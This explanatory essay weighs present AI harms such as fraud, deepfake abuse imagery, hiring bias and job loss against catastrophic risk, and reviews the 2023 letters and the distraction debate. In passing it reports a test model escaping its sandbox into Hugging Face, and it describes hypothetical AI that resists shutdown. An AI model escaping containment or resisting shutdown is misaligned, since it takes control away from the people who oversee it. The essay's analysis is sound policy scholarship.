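# Prioritizing present AI harms over speculative catastrophe in policy and funding

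## What is being prioritized, and who disagrees

Artificial intelligence already causes several kinds of harm, and many of the people who build and study it think it could one day cause a disaster. Legislatures have limited hearing days and foundations have fixed budgets, so even officials who believe every AI problem matters must put some ahead of others.

People who work on AI disagree sharply about which risks to address first. Many researchers, advocates and officials argue that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity, and that laws and funding should first address discrimination, fraud, lost work and the concentration of power in a few companies. Their opponents reply that a catastrophe is likely enough, or would be bad enough, to justify separate work on preventing it. Some deny that the two causes compete at all.

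### Present harm, catastrophe and extinction

Present AI harms are harms caused by AI systems already in use. For example, when a screening program rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, she loses a chance at a job, and an investigator with access to the records can find out how many others have too.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes or enables mass death or a comparable disaster, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives the example of AI inside an autonomous nuclear strike system, where unexpected behaviour could kill millions. A flawed and rather stupid system would be more likely to fail in this way than a brilliant one.

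Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual example is an AI system far more capable than people, which pursues a goal at odds with theirs and resists being switched off. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that philosophers also count an unrecoverable dystopia or a permanent collapse of civilization, but that the argument about AI is mostly about extinction. They also find that some writers on both sides use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. The difference matters a good deal to funders, because an argument that AI will not kill everyone does not show that it will not kill a million people.

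Journalists and researchers often describe the choice as one between present and future problems, or "near-term" and "long-term" ones. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers were using these terms for four separate things: how advanced the AI systems are, how soon the effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Confusing these can lead critics to rebut a claim their opponent did not make. For instance, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's case never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon.

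The time labels are also inaccurate. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, observe that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures of control could do serious damage within a decade. By 2026, some of the loudest warnings were about the near future. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10 percent. Much of the job loss that people count as a present harm would happen in the same decade.

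The two sets of problems differ mainly in certainty. An official can count fraud complaints, however imperfectly, but nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past frequencies, because none has happened. The risk is speculative in that sense, though that does not make it false. The choice is harder because the worst outcomes are also the least certain. Prunkl and Whittlestone remark that anyone who wants to work on the largest impacts may have to accept more speculative questions.

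### The letters of 2023

The disagreement is older than 2023, but four documents published that spring and summer gave it its present shape. In March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and eventually collected 31,810 signatures. It warned of propaganda and automated jobs, and also of "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people. The research it cited included "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

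Those four rejected the letter in a reply published on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023), a research institute that Gebru founded. They attributed the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present choices. They said it addressed none of the harms already under way, among which they listed the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the surge in synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model architectures, and to hold them responsible for what their systems produce. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

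The letter's signatories had also asked for liability for harm caused by AI and for watermarks to identify synthetic media, so the complaint that the letter addressed none of these harms is slightly overstated. The DAIR authors said they agreed with the call for watermarks. The two groups disagreed less about remedies than about what the danger was and whom to blame for it.

On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not mention other AI harms or rank extinction above them. In the release, the center's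 director, Dan Hendrycks, asked governments to confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use.

Critics doubted that the signatories were sincere. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)*, which appeared the next day, argued that if the industry leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to national governments.

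In late June 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarize it, the editors objected that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, encourages investment, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. Price and Connelly (2023) replied within a month in *Nature and the Machines*. Both had led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk or its sister institute, so they were hardly neutral, but their objection does not depend on who makes it. They argued that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that *Nature* had not assembled the expertise to show that an AI catastrophe was improbable enough.

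### Four positions

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks an AI catastrophe is too unlikely to guide policy. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that he could not categorically rule out extinction by AI but would put it "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow". He took the same position in October in a conversation with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He still considers the technology powerful, and has argued that something like human-level general intelligence may already exist. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calling the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", because she does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

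Kaplan and Melanie Mitchell both respond to the scenario in which a machine turns on people. Someone who rejects that scenario still has to consider misuse. Swoboda and colleagues describe how people could cause mass death by using AI to make weapons. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed a system designed to find medicines, and it generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Kaplan himself counts biological warfare among the real existential risks.

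Other people accept that catastrophe is possible but still put present harms first. Müller and Spielkamp make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they start from rights and reject the common argument that even a 1 percent chance of extinction, multiplied by endless future generations, outweighs any harm to people alive today. They also suggest that rights violations can weaken a democracy until it can no longer coordinate against any existential threat, in which case present harms could themselves lead to catastrophe. They call this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and think longtermists give it far too little attention, though they concede that empirical research would be needed to show how common such blind spots are and what effects they have.

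Some people, including Price and Connelly, think that both present harms and catastrophic risks deserve effort. Price and Connelly call it absurd to assume that nobody can worry about two things at once. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued similarly in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute itself joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter that asked for three US policies to address current and future harms together. The most detailed version of this position is *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), which defines the field of AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. On this view, bias and privacy belong to the field as fully as bioterrorism does, and funders should judge each project on its merits. That is sensible advice, but funders still face the hard task of comparing a project that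 will prevent some number of wrongful rejections with one that may reduce a small probability of catastrophe by an unknown amount.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts catastrophe first because if everyone dies, every other improvement is lost too. In one of a pair of essays that the news site Zeteo ran in September 2026, he argued that the threat is real and the response must be immediate. The tech critic Paris Marx took the opposing side in the other essay, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Bristow and colleagues report that people who share Soares's view commonly worry that working on algorithmic harms alone amounts to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

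Bristow and colleagues attribute the dispute to two disagreements. The first is about how likely it is that someone will build an AI system that nobody can control. The second is about values, since some people want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and others want to help those who carry the heaviest burdens now. New evidence could move a person from Kaplan's view of the odds to Soares's. It would do less to resolve a disagreement between two people who both put the odds at 10 percent but want to spend the money differently.

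### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger backed him and put the risk at more than 10 percent, a figure Hinton called "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's number, although Hubinger's estimate covers a full decade. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that such predictions are guesses, and in her recent book she takes the wide spread of published estimates as a sign that "we are clueless".

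The heads of the AI laboratories are now also asking for a slower pace. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within a year, according to The Irish Times, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed calls to slow development. Marx suspects self-interest in the industry's warnings, but several other critics do not. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith but objects that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at his number.

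Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, also believes that they are sincere. In his 10 September post, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) denies that extinction by 2030 is a serious prospect. He argues that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it would get from there to killing every last person, and he has never seen that done with any sophistication. He also argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" every time someone raises the alarm. He offers no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and Swoboda and colleagues found none when they examined a similar claim a year earlier.

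Marcus rejects the idea that AI will cause human extinction soon, but he considers lesser disasters quite possible and does not oppose regulation. In 2023 he signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023). On 5 October 2026 he predicted that AI would cause deaths and called self-regulation insufficient, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

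Both sides' accounts fit an event from the summer, when a model OpenAI was testing got out of what its engineers took for a sealed environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Coxon pointed to this event when CNN asked him how extinction might come about. Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, attributes it to the company switching off the usual safeguards and accidentally leaving a route to the internet open. The intrusion was a present harm whichever of them is right, and a rule requiring laboratories to secure their tests would address both concerns.

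Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder case for prioritizing present harms on 2 November. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, but he added that the focus on existential risk was crowding out "1,000 other things". His main example was work, where he wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to assist employees rather than replace them. Mollick accepts the risk and objects only to how much attention it gets, but he gave no measurements to show that it draws attention away from other issues.

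Anyone setting priorities can begin with the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, and restate it as claims that evidence could refute. They can then estimate the size of present harms, decide how much weight to give a disputed probability of catastrophe, and compare what the next dollar would achieve on each side. The next questions are who bears the harm, who sets the priorities, whether attention, lawmaking and money for one cause shrink when the other gains, and whether to address corporate concentration before either. The last step is to choose which rules to pass first and check whether rules against present harms would help or hinder preparation for a catastrophe.

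## Turning the distraction charge into claims that can be tested

Mollick complains that the focus on extinction crowds out other issues, and Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that it takes the focus away from what matters now. Neither specified whose attention had moved, or what they would expect to see if they were wrong. The distraction argument is usually made this loosely. Swoboda and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to set it out step by step, drawing on newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews.

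### Four alleged effects of extinction talk

Their version has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that these four effects, if they exist, distract from present AI harms. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

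Funding for generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, according to the 2024 AI Index Report, which the authors cite. They find no evidence that extinction talk caused the rise, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it attracted investors and also made more people worry about where AI was heading. They also do not see why a richer industry must neglect present harms, since some of the money could go toward fixing them. The ChatGPT explanation is plausible, but the authors do not test it. They could have checked, for instance, whether investment jumped after prominent warnings.

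Executives are prominent in AI policy too, though academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' influence to the power and money they already had. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own products, usually by playing down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues concede that executives who push for self-regulation could draw effort away from present harms, but reply that companies push for it in most markets and that a longer list of dangers gives legislators more reason to regulate now.

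Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gives a reason to doubt that reply. In an essay in The Wire Science, he argues that acknowledging a distant threat costs companies little. He expects "mitigating" extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost far less than reversing job displacement or inequality. If he is right, a company can support regulation in general while still avoiding the expensive kind.

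There is less evidence about how companies frame the debate. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024, and that Google took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's staff agreements kept employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. This looks to them like a company restricting talk of all harms, rather than using extinction to distract from the others. They accept that companies could distract people by discussing only imaginary systems and belittling current harms, but they think this would be risky, because frightened politicians might regulate more.

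Each of those examples is a single news story. Meta provides a better one. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, reports that Meta turned out in force at the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to promote a very positive view of the technology. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have recently called for a slower pace, which makes the finding of "limited evidence" that companies frame debate around future risks look dated.

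California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and colleagues infer from this small sample that extinction talk was not steering legislation. They grant that a law could in principle distract from present harms if it burdened companies only once AI reached some future capability.

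The paper also rejects the second premise. It argues that attention and resources do not always come from a fixed total, and that people who worry about extinction have to consider many smaller risks that might lead to it. It accepts that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone concerned with present harms might start by removing bias and toxic language from training data, which someone concerned with loss of control might think ineffective. Overall, the paper judges the argument "largely unsupported".

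One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper lists his affiliation, and anyone can check its reasoning, but his employer has an interest in the answer.

Even if all of the paper's answers are right, the reconstruction shows only that these four effects do not establish distraction. Extinction talk could still set back work on present harms in some other way, and none of the four effects concerns grants for research on present harms or the people who do it. The paper adds some evidence on search interest and funding for AI ethics groups, but its premise-by-premise analysis does not cover those questions.

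### Finite attention

Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, and three co-authors, one of them a vice president at Google, describe such a route in their Noema essay. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so a whole field can end up focusing on the same thing. Because extinction is so severe, Richards and his co-authors expect concern about it to distort public understanding, research funding, corporate priorities and regulation. They therefore reject the view that every AI risk should be a priority. Calo makes a similar point about the extinction statement, whose use of the word "priority" seems to him to imply that money and attention are limited.

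Richards and his co-authors also fear distraction from problems outside AI, including climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises, which complicates any test. Extinction stories might take newspaper space from climate change while coverage of biased software grows, because AI as a whole has become a bigger story. A researcher who compared only AI topics would see no distraction. Richards and his co-authors partly allow for this in their essay, granting that discussion of rogue AI draws policymakers and the public to AI safety.

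They also claim that prioritizing existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true." Limited attention cannot explain this asymmetry, because a committee that spends its afternoon on hiring software also has less time for biological weapons. The claim depends on a further premise, which they do hold, that dealing with present problems also reduces the danger of extinction.

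### Five claims in one word

Richards and his co-authors list regulators, the public and researchers among those who could be distracted. Bristow and colleagues, who collected the complaints each side makes about the other, list regulators, academics and funders. These groups can be distracted in different ways, and evidence about one group is only weak evidence about the others. The charge is easier to test if it is split into five claims.

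| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Public concern:** extinction talk makes people worry less about present AI harms | In a randomized experiment, people who read about extinction rate bias or fraud as less serious than other readers do | An experiment large enough to detect a modest drop finds none |
| **Lawmaking:** extinction talk leads legislatures to pass fewer or weaker laws against present harms | A discrimination bill loses its hearing, sponsor or staff to a catastrophe bill and does not get them back | Legislatures that take up catastrophe bills pass as many present-harm laws as similar legislatures that do not |
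| **Money:** extinction talk reduces funding for work on present harms | A funder cuts or refuses such grants in order to pay for work on catastrophe | The catastrophe money comes from donors who would not otherwise have funded work on present harms |
| **Researchers:** extinction talk leaves fewer people studying present harms | People who would have studied bias or labour go into catastrophe research instead | Catastrophe research recruits from unrelated fields, and research on present harms keeps its people |
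| **Definition:** extinction talk changes what regulators think they have to solve | Successive drafts of a rule move from AI in use to dangers from future systems, and the drafters cite extinction | The scope stays the same, or changes for another reason, such as lobbying or limits on an agency's powers |

People often treat evidence against one of the five claims as evidence against all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this mistake. It cites a survey experiment in which extinction stories did not reduce concern about current harms. It treats this result as evidence that such stories don't distract individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted.

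Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat evidence that extinction talk is influential as proof that something else has lost out. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the extinction statement. The warning had clearly reached politicians, but to support the lawmaking claim someone would have to find a bill that fared worse because of it. Similarly, AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* complains of a stark imbalance of money at the expense of advocacy for human rights and democracy, but one cause can have far more money than another without having taken any from it. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) comes closer to the money claim by asserting that catastrophe talk steers investors toward philosophers who study future existential threats. Grant records could test that if they also showed what those investors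 would have funded instead.

That last condition applies to most of the table, because crowding out means a loss relative to what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles on AI one year, 40 of them about bias, and 400 the next year, 80 of them about bias. Coverage of bias has doubled, while its share has fallen from 40 to 20 percent. Neither figure shows whether stories about extinction crowded out coverage of bias. If the paper would have run 100 articles on bias without the extinction stories, those stories displaced 20. If it would have run 60, they led to 20 more. Researchers can estimate what would have happened by comparing similar newspapers, legislatures or funders, but not from a trend alone.

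The definition claim can be true even when the other four are false. Even if the public worries about bias as much as before, and legislators, funders and researchers devote the same effort to it, they could all be focusing on a badly chosen version of the problem. Counting laws or dollars would not reveal this. For example, an agency might respond to hiring discrimination by testing a general-purpose model in a laboratory when the damage comes from how employers use a small screening program.

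Richards and his co-authors give a similar example. Limits on the open release of models and datasets make sense to someone trying to prevent an autonomous AI from escaping human control, but they could hinder rules for transparency or against monopolies.

Swoboda and colleagues count Newsom's veto as evidence that politicians were not distracted, and for the governor that seems fair. But he objected that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialized ones that might prove just as disruptive. In effect, he was saying the bill defined the problem too narrowly, which is close to what critics of extinction talk have in mind.

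The definition claim is also the hardest to disprove, since almost any law leaves something out. Anyone who makes this claim should name a specific rule and the harm that rule would have covered if nobody had talked about extinction.

### Is it really about status?

Some people concerned with extinction doubt that the charge is about attention at all. Bristow and colleagues report that critics have had their concerns dismissed as "merely arguments about status". On a fuller version of this reading, the charge comes from rivalry over influence. Campaigners against drunk driving do not accuse campaigners against speeding of distracting the public, because they are often the same people and publicity for one cause helps the other. By contrast, the most prominent voices on AI extinction and on AI discrimination mostly belong to separate groups that distrust each other. When a government acts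 on extinction, it implies that the first group was right, and officials may then take that group more seriously on every other AI question. The second group loses influence even if officials have time for both issues.

This would explain why the charge is so heated and why the people making it seldom produce budgets. But either side can accuse the other of seeking status. Calo thinks extinction warnings raise the standing of the people closest to AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which catalogues arguments about AI risk, includes one speaker who attributed the warnings to male status anxiety.

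The status reading also poorly fits some of the people who make the charge. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said on the first day of the Bletchley summit that "proximate challenges" should not be "crowded out" by speculative predictions, according to The New Daily's *Meta warns AI could interfere with 2024 UK elections* (2023). Two days later, in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, Kuszynski (2023) warned on ConservativeHome that governments might regulate AI as an "omnipotent monolith". A Meta executive and a writer for a British Conservative site are unlikely to be siding with Timnit Gebru in a feud. Clegg had commercial reasons to prefer lighter rules on the technology itself, but that motive is different from group loyalty.

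Even where status motivates the distraction charge, the five claims remain unsettled, because a researcher defending her field's reputation may also have lost a grant. An experiment could test the status explanation by showing critics the same extinction warning, attributed either to an ally or to an opponent. If they call it a distraction only when it comes from the opponent, that would give the status explanation a good deal of support.

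### Sorting one quotation

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, told The Atlantic that people were using a "ghost story" about AI to "hijack attention around what is the problem that regulation needs to solve" (quoted in *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs*, fromjason.xyz, 2025).

Whittaker is making a definition claim. By "attention" she means attention to the question of what regulation is for, rather than public concern. She does not mention grants or researchers, and she does not predict fewer laws. Neither a survey showing that people worry about bias as much as ever nor a long list of new deepfake laws would count against her claim. She also implies that somebody is telling the story on purpose. That accusation needs separate evidence, such as a company's instructions to its lobbyists, because regulators could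 change their view of the problem without anyone having planned it.

To test the rest, a researcher could take a rule that officials began drafting before the spring of 2023 and finished afterwards, and compare the harms each version covers. If the later drafts dropped harms from AI already in use, the researcher would still have to rule out other causes. ChatGPT also gave officials a reason to look at general-purpose models, as did the industry's promises of imminent artificial general intelligence. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* blames that prospect for "tilting the scales" in debates about AI's effects on society, and a company can promise it without mentioning extinction.

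## Estimating the size of present AI harms

Anyone dividing a budget needs to know how large present AI harms are, whether or not talk of extinction draws attention away from them. Few of the published figures are much help to funders, even though they look precise. For example, the report that Americans lost $21 billion to online crime doesn't show how much of that loss AI caused, or how much a new rule would save.

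Estimates of AI harm are clearer when they separate total, added and preventable loss. The total loss is all the damage in cases that involved AI. The added loss is the part that would not have happened without AI. It can be smaller than the total, since a swindler without a voice-cloning tool may telephone the victim himself. The preventable loss is what a particular policy would stop, so estimating it requires naming the policy. It can exceed the added loss, because a measure that hinders fraud in general also stops fraud that doesn't involve AI.

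### Fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. For the first time, it also counted complaints that referred to AI separately. According to PPC Land, there were 22,364 of these, with losses of just over $893 million. They made up 2.2 percent of complaints and 4.3 percent of losses, with an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average.

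iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of AI-related losses. That is 71 percent of those losses, compared with 41 percent of all losses. These scams tend to take large sums with or without AI, so the higher average loss in AI-related cases doesn't show that AI doubles what a victim loses.

The FBI says its count of AI-related complaints may be too low, which is plausible because victims often can't tell whether a voice was cloned. But the count may also include complaints that mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI trading scheme.

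The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which keeps a separate count, put reported fraud losses at about $16 billion in 2025, a record and about 25 percent more than the year before. Adding this to the FBI's total could count some losses twice, because the FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

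FTC data don't establish that AI caused the growth. In 2024 the number of fraud reports stayed stable, but the share of people reporting a loss rose from 27 to 38 percent. More persuasive scams would produce that pattern, but so would people no longer reporting failed attempts.

Many victims never report, and some organizations scale up the official figures to allow for this. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, and that AI-enabled fraud cost them $6.3 billion. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so they add no information about AI's share of the losses. The AI estimate also depends on the assumption that victims of AI fraud report as rarely as other victims.

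Companies that sell fraud protection have a reason to prefer large estimates of fraud losses. ScamVerify puts losses for 2025 at $100 billion to $139 billion, and says the FBI estimates that reported losses are only 15 to 20 percent of actual losses. The choice between 15 and 20 percent changes the total by about $35 billion, nearly 40 times the AI-related losses that victims reported. An adviser who sees such an estimate should ask where the reporting rate came from, and start with the reported losses if nobody can say.

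### A worked fraud example

Suppose a legislature is considering two rules. One would require companies that sell voice- and video-cloning tools to check that the person being cloned has agreed. The other would require banks to hold large first payments to a new recipient for a day. The payment rule would apply to all cyber-enabled fraud. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts reported losses from such fraud at $17.7 billion.

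| Quantity | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss in AI-related complaints | $893 million | Reported to the FBI, 2025 |
| Share that would not have happened without AI | 40 percent | **Assumed** |
| Added loss | $357 million | 40 percent of $893 million |
| Share of the added loss that the cloning rule stops | 20 percent | **Assumed** |
| Preventable loss, cloning rule | $71 million | 20 percent of $357 million |
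| Share of all cyber-enabled fraud losses that the payment delay stops | 10 percent | **Assumed** |
| Preventable loss, payment delay | $1.77 billion | 10 percent of $17.7 billion |

On these assumptions, the payment delay saves about 25 times as much as the cloning rule, although it has nothing to do with AI. The 40 percent is the hardest assumption to defend, but the ranking doesn't depend on it. Even if the cloning rule eliminated all $893 million, a delay that stopped just over 5 percent of cyber-enabled fraud would save more.

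Undercounting AI fraud would matter more. If the FBI had missed four out of five AI cases, total AI fraud losses would be about $4.5 billion, and the delay would have to stop a quarter of all cyber-enabled fraud to prevent as much loss as a perfect cloning rule. The delay would also inconvenience honest customers and do little about cryptocurrency, which the Consumer Federation of America says is involved in over half of reported losses.

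The record of an existing rule is a reason for caution about both assumed success rates. Quartz reports that the FTC brought twelve enforcement actions and recovered more than $70 million in roughly two years under its rule against impersonating businesses and government. Consumers reported losing $2.95 billion to imposter scams in 2024 alone. The rule may have deterred other scams, but the recoveries don't measure how many.

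### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

US platforms must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. This looks like a 22-fold increase in AI-made abuse imagery from 2024 to 2025.

Most of the increase came from Amazon's AI services, which submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. These reports concerned material found in data gathered for training AI models and contained no information that investigators could act on. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, called Amazon's volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Just over 7,000 reports involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and more than 30,000 involved users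 who had uploaded a file in an attempt to generate it.

Nearly 80 percent of the 485,000 AI-related reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-made imagery, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. Newspapers had treated the total as a measure of such imagery. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, traces the confusion to a single checkbox on the reporting form, which companies ticked for old photographs found in training data, newly generated images and text prompts.

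The figure of 7,000 is a count of reports, and one report can cover a single image or a large collection. The count also depends on which companies look for such material, and someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer has no provider to report them.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, counts individual images and videos. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made ones, 14 percent more than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that AI videos rose from 13 to 3,440.

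That percentage is correct, but it reflects the tiny starting number more than the present scale. IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* gives 63,682 criminal videos in all, so about 5 percent were AI videos. The true share may be higher. Analysts used to recognize AI images partly by an overly polished look, and IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says this no longer worked in 2025.

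When an AI video shows a recognizable child, nearly all of the harm it does to that child is additional, because the video would not exist without AI. How much of this harm can be prevented depends on where offenders make the material. A filter on a commercial service can stop that service's users, but not people who run the software themselves. These counts also exclude adult victims of sexual deepfakes, because both organizations deal only with children.

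### Discrimination

Most patients whom a scoring program ranks too low never find out. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of discrimination, so researchers have to audit the programs.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, *Science*, 2019) is one of the best audits. It examined a commercial program that a large hospital used to choose patients for extra care, comparing the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. The program predicted medical costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. In a simulation that removed the bias, the Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

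The simulation compares a biased program with a corrected one, so it measures the loss that correcting the program could prevent. Measuring how much loss the program added would require data the simulation lacks on whom doctors would have chosen without it. A regulator may need to know only the preventable loss. When the researchers changed the program to predict health as well as cost, their measure of bias fell by 84 percent.

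Researchers have a good human baseline for discrimination in hiring. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Screening software adds to racial discrimination only where it discriminates more than the recruiters it replaces.

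Two 2025 studies of language models give conflicting answers on racial bias in hiring. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, by An, Huang, Lin and Tai, reports that models scoring about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities favoured women and marked down Black men. It estimates that these biases could change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by Karvonen and Marks, reports differences in interview rates of up to 12 percent, in favour of Black and female candidates, when prompts included details such as company descriptions.

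The bias evidently depends on the model and the instructions, so neither result can represent the whole labour market. Estimating the total would mean multiplying the gap by the number of applications that models screen and by the share of cases in which the model's score decides the outcome, but these experiments measure only the gap.

### Lost work

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the source of the most quoted figure on AI and jobs. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower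 than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest.

Total employment among young workers in the sample fell 1.9 percent, while employment at all ages grew about 6 percent, so the 19 percent figure does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. Companies had hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, and layoffs don't explain the gap. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

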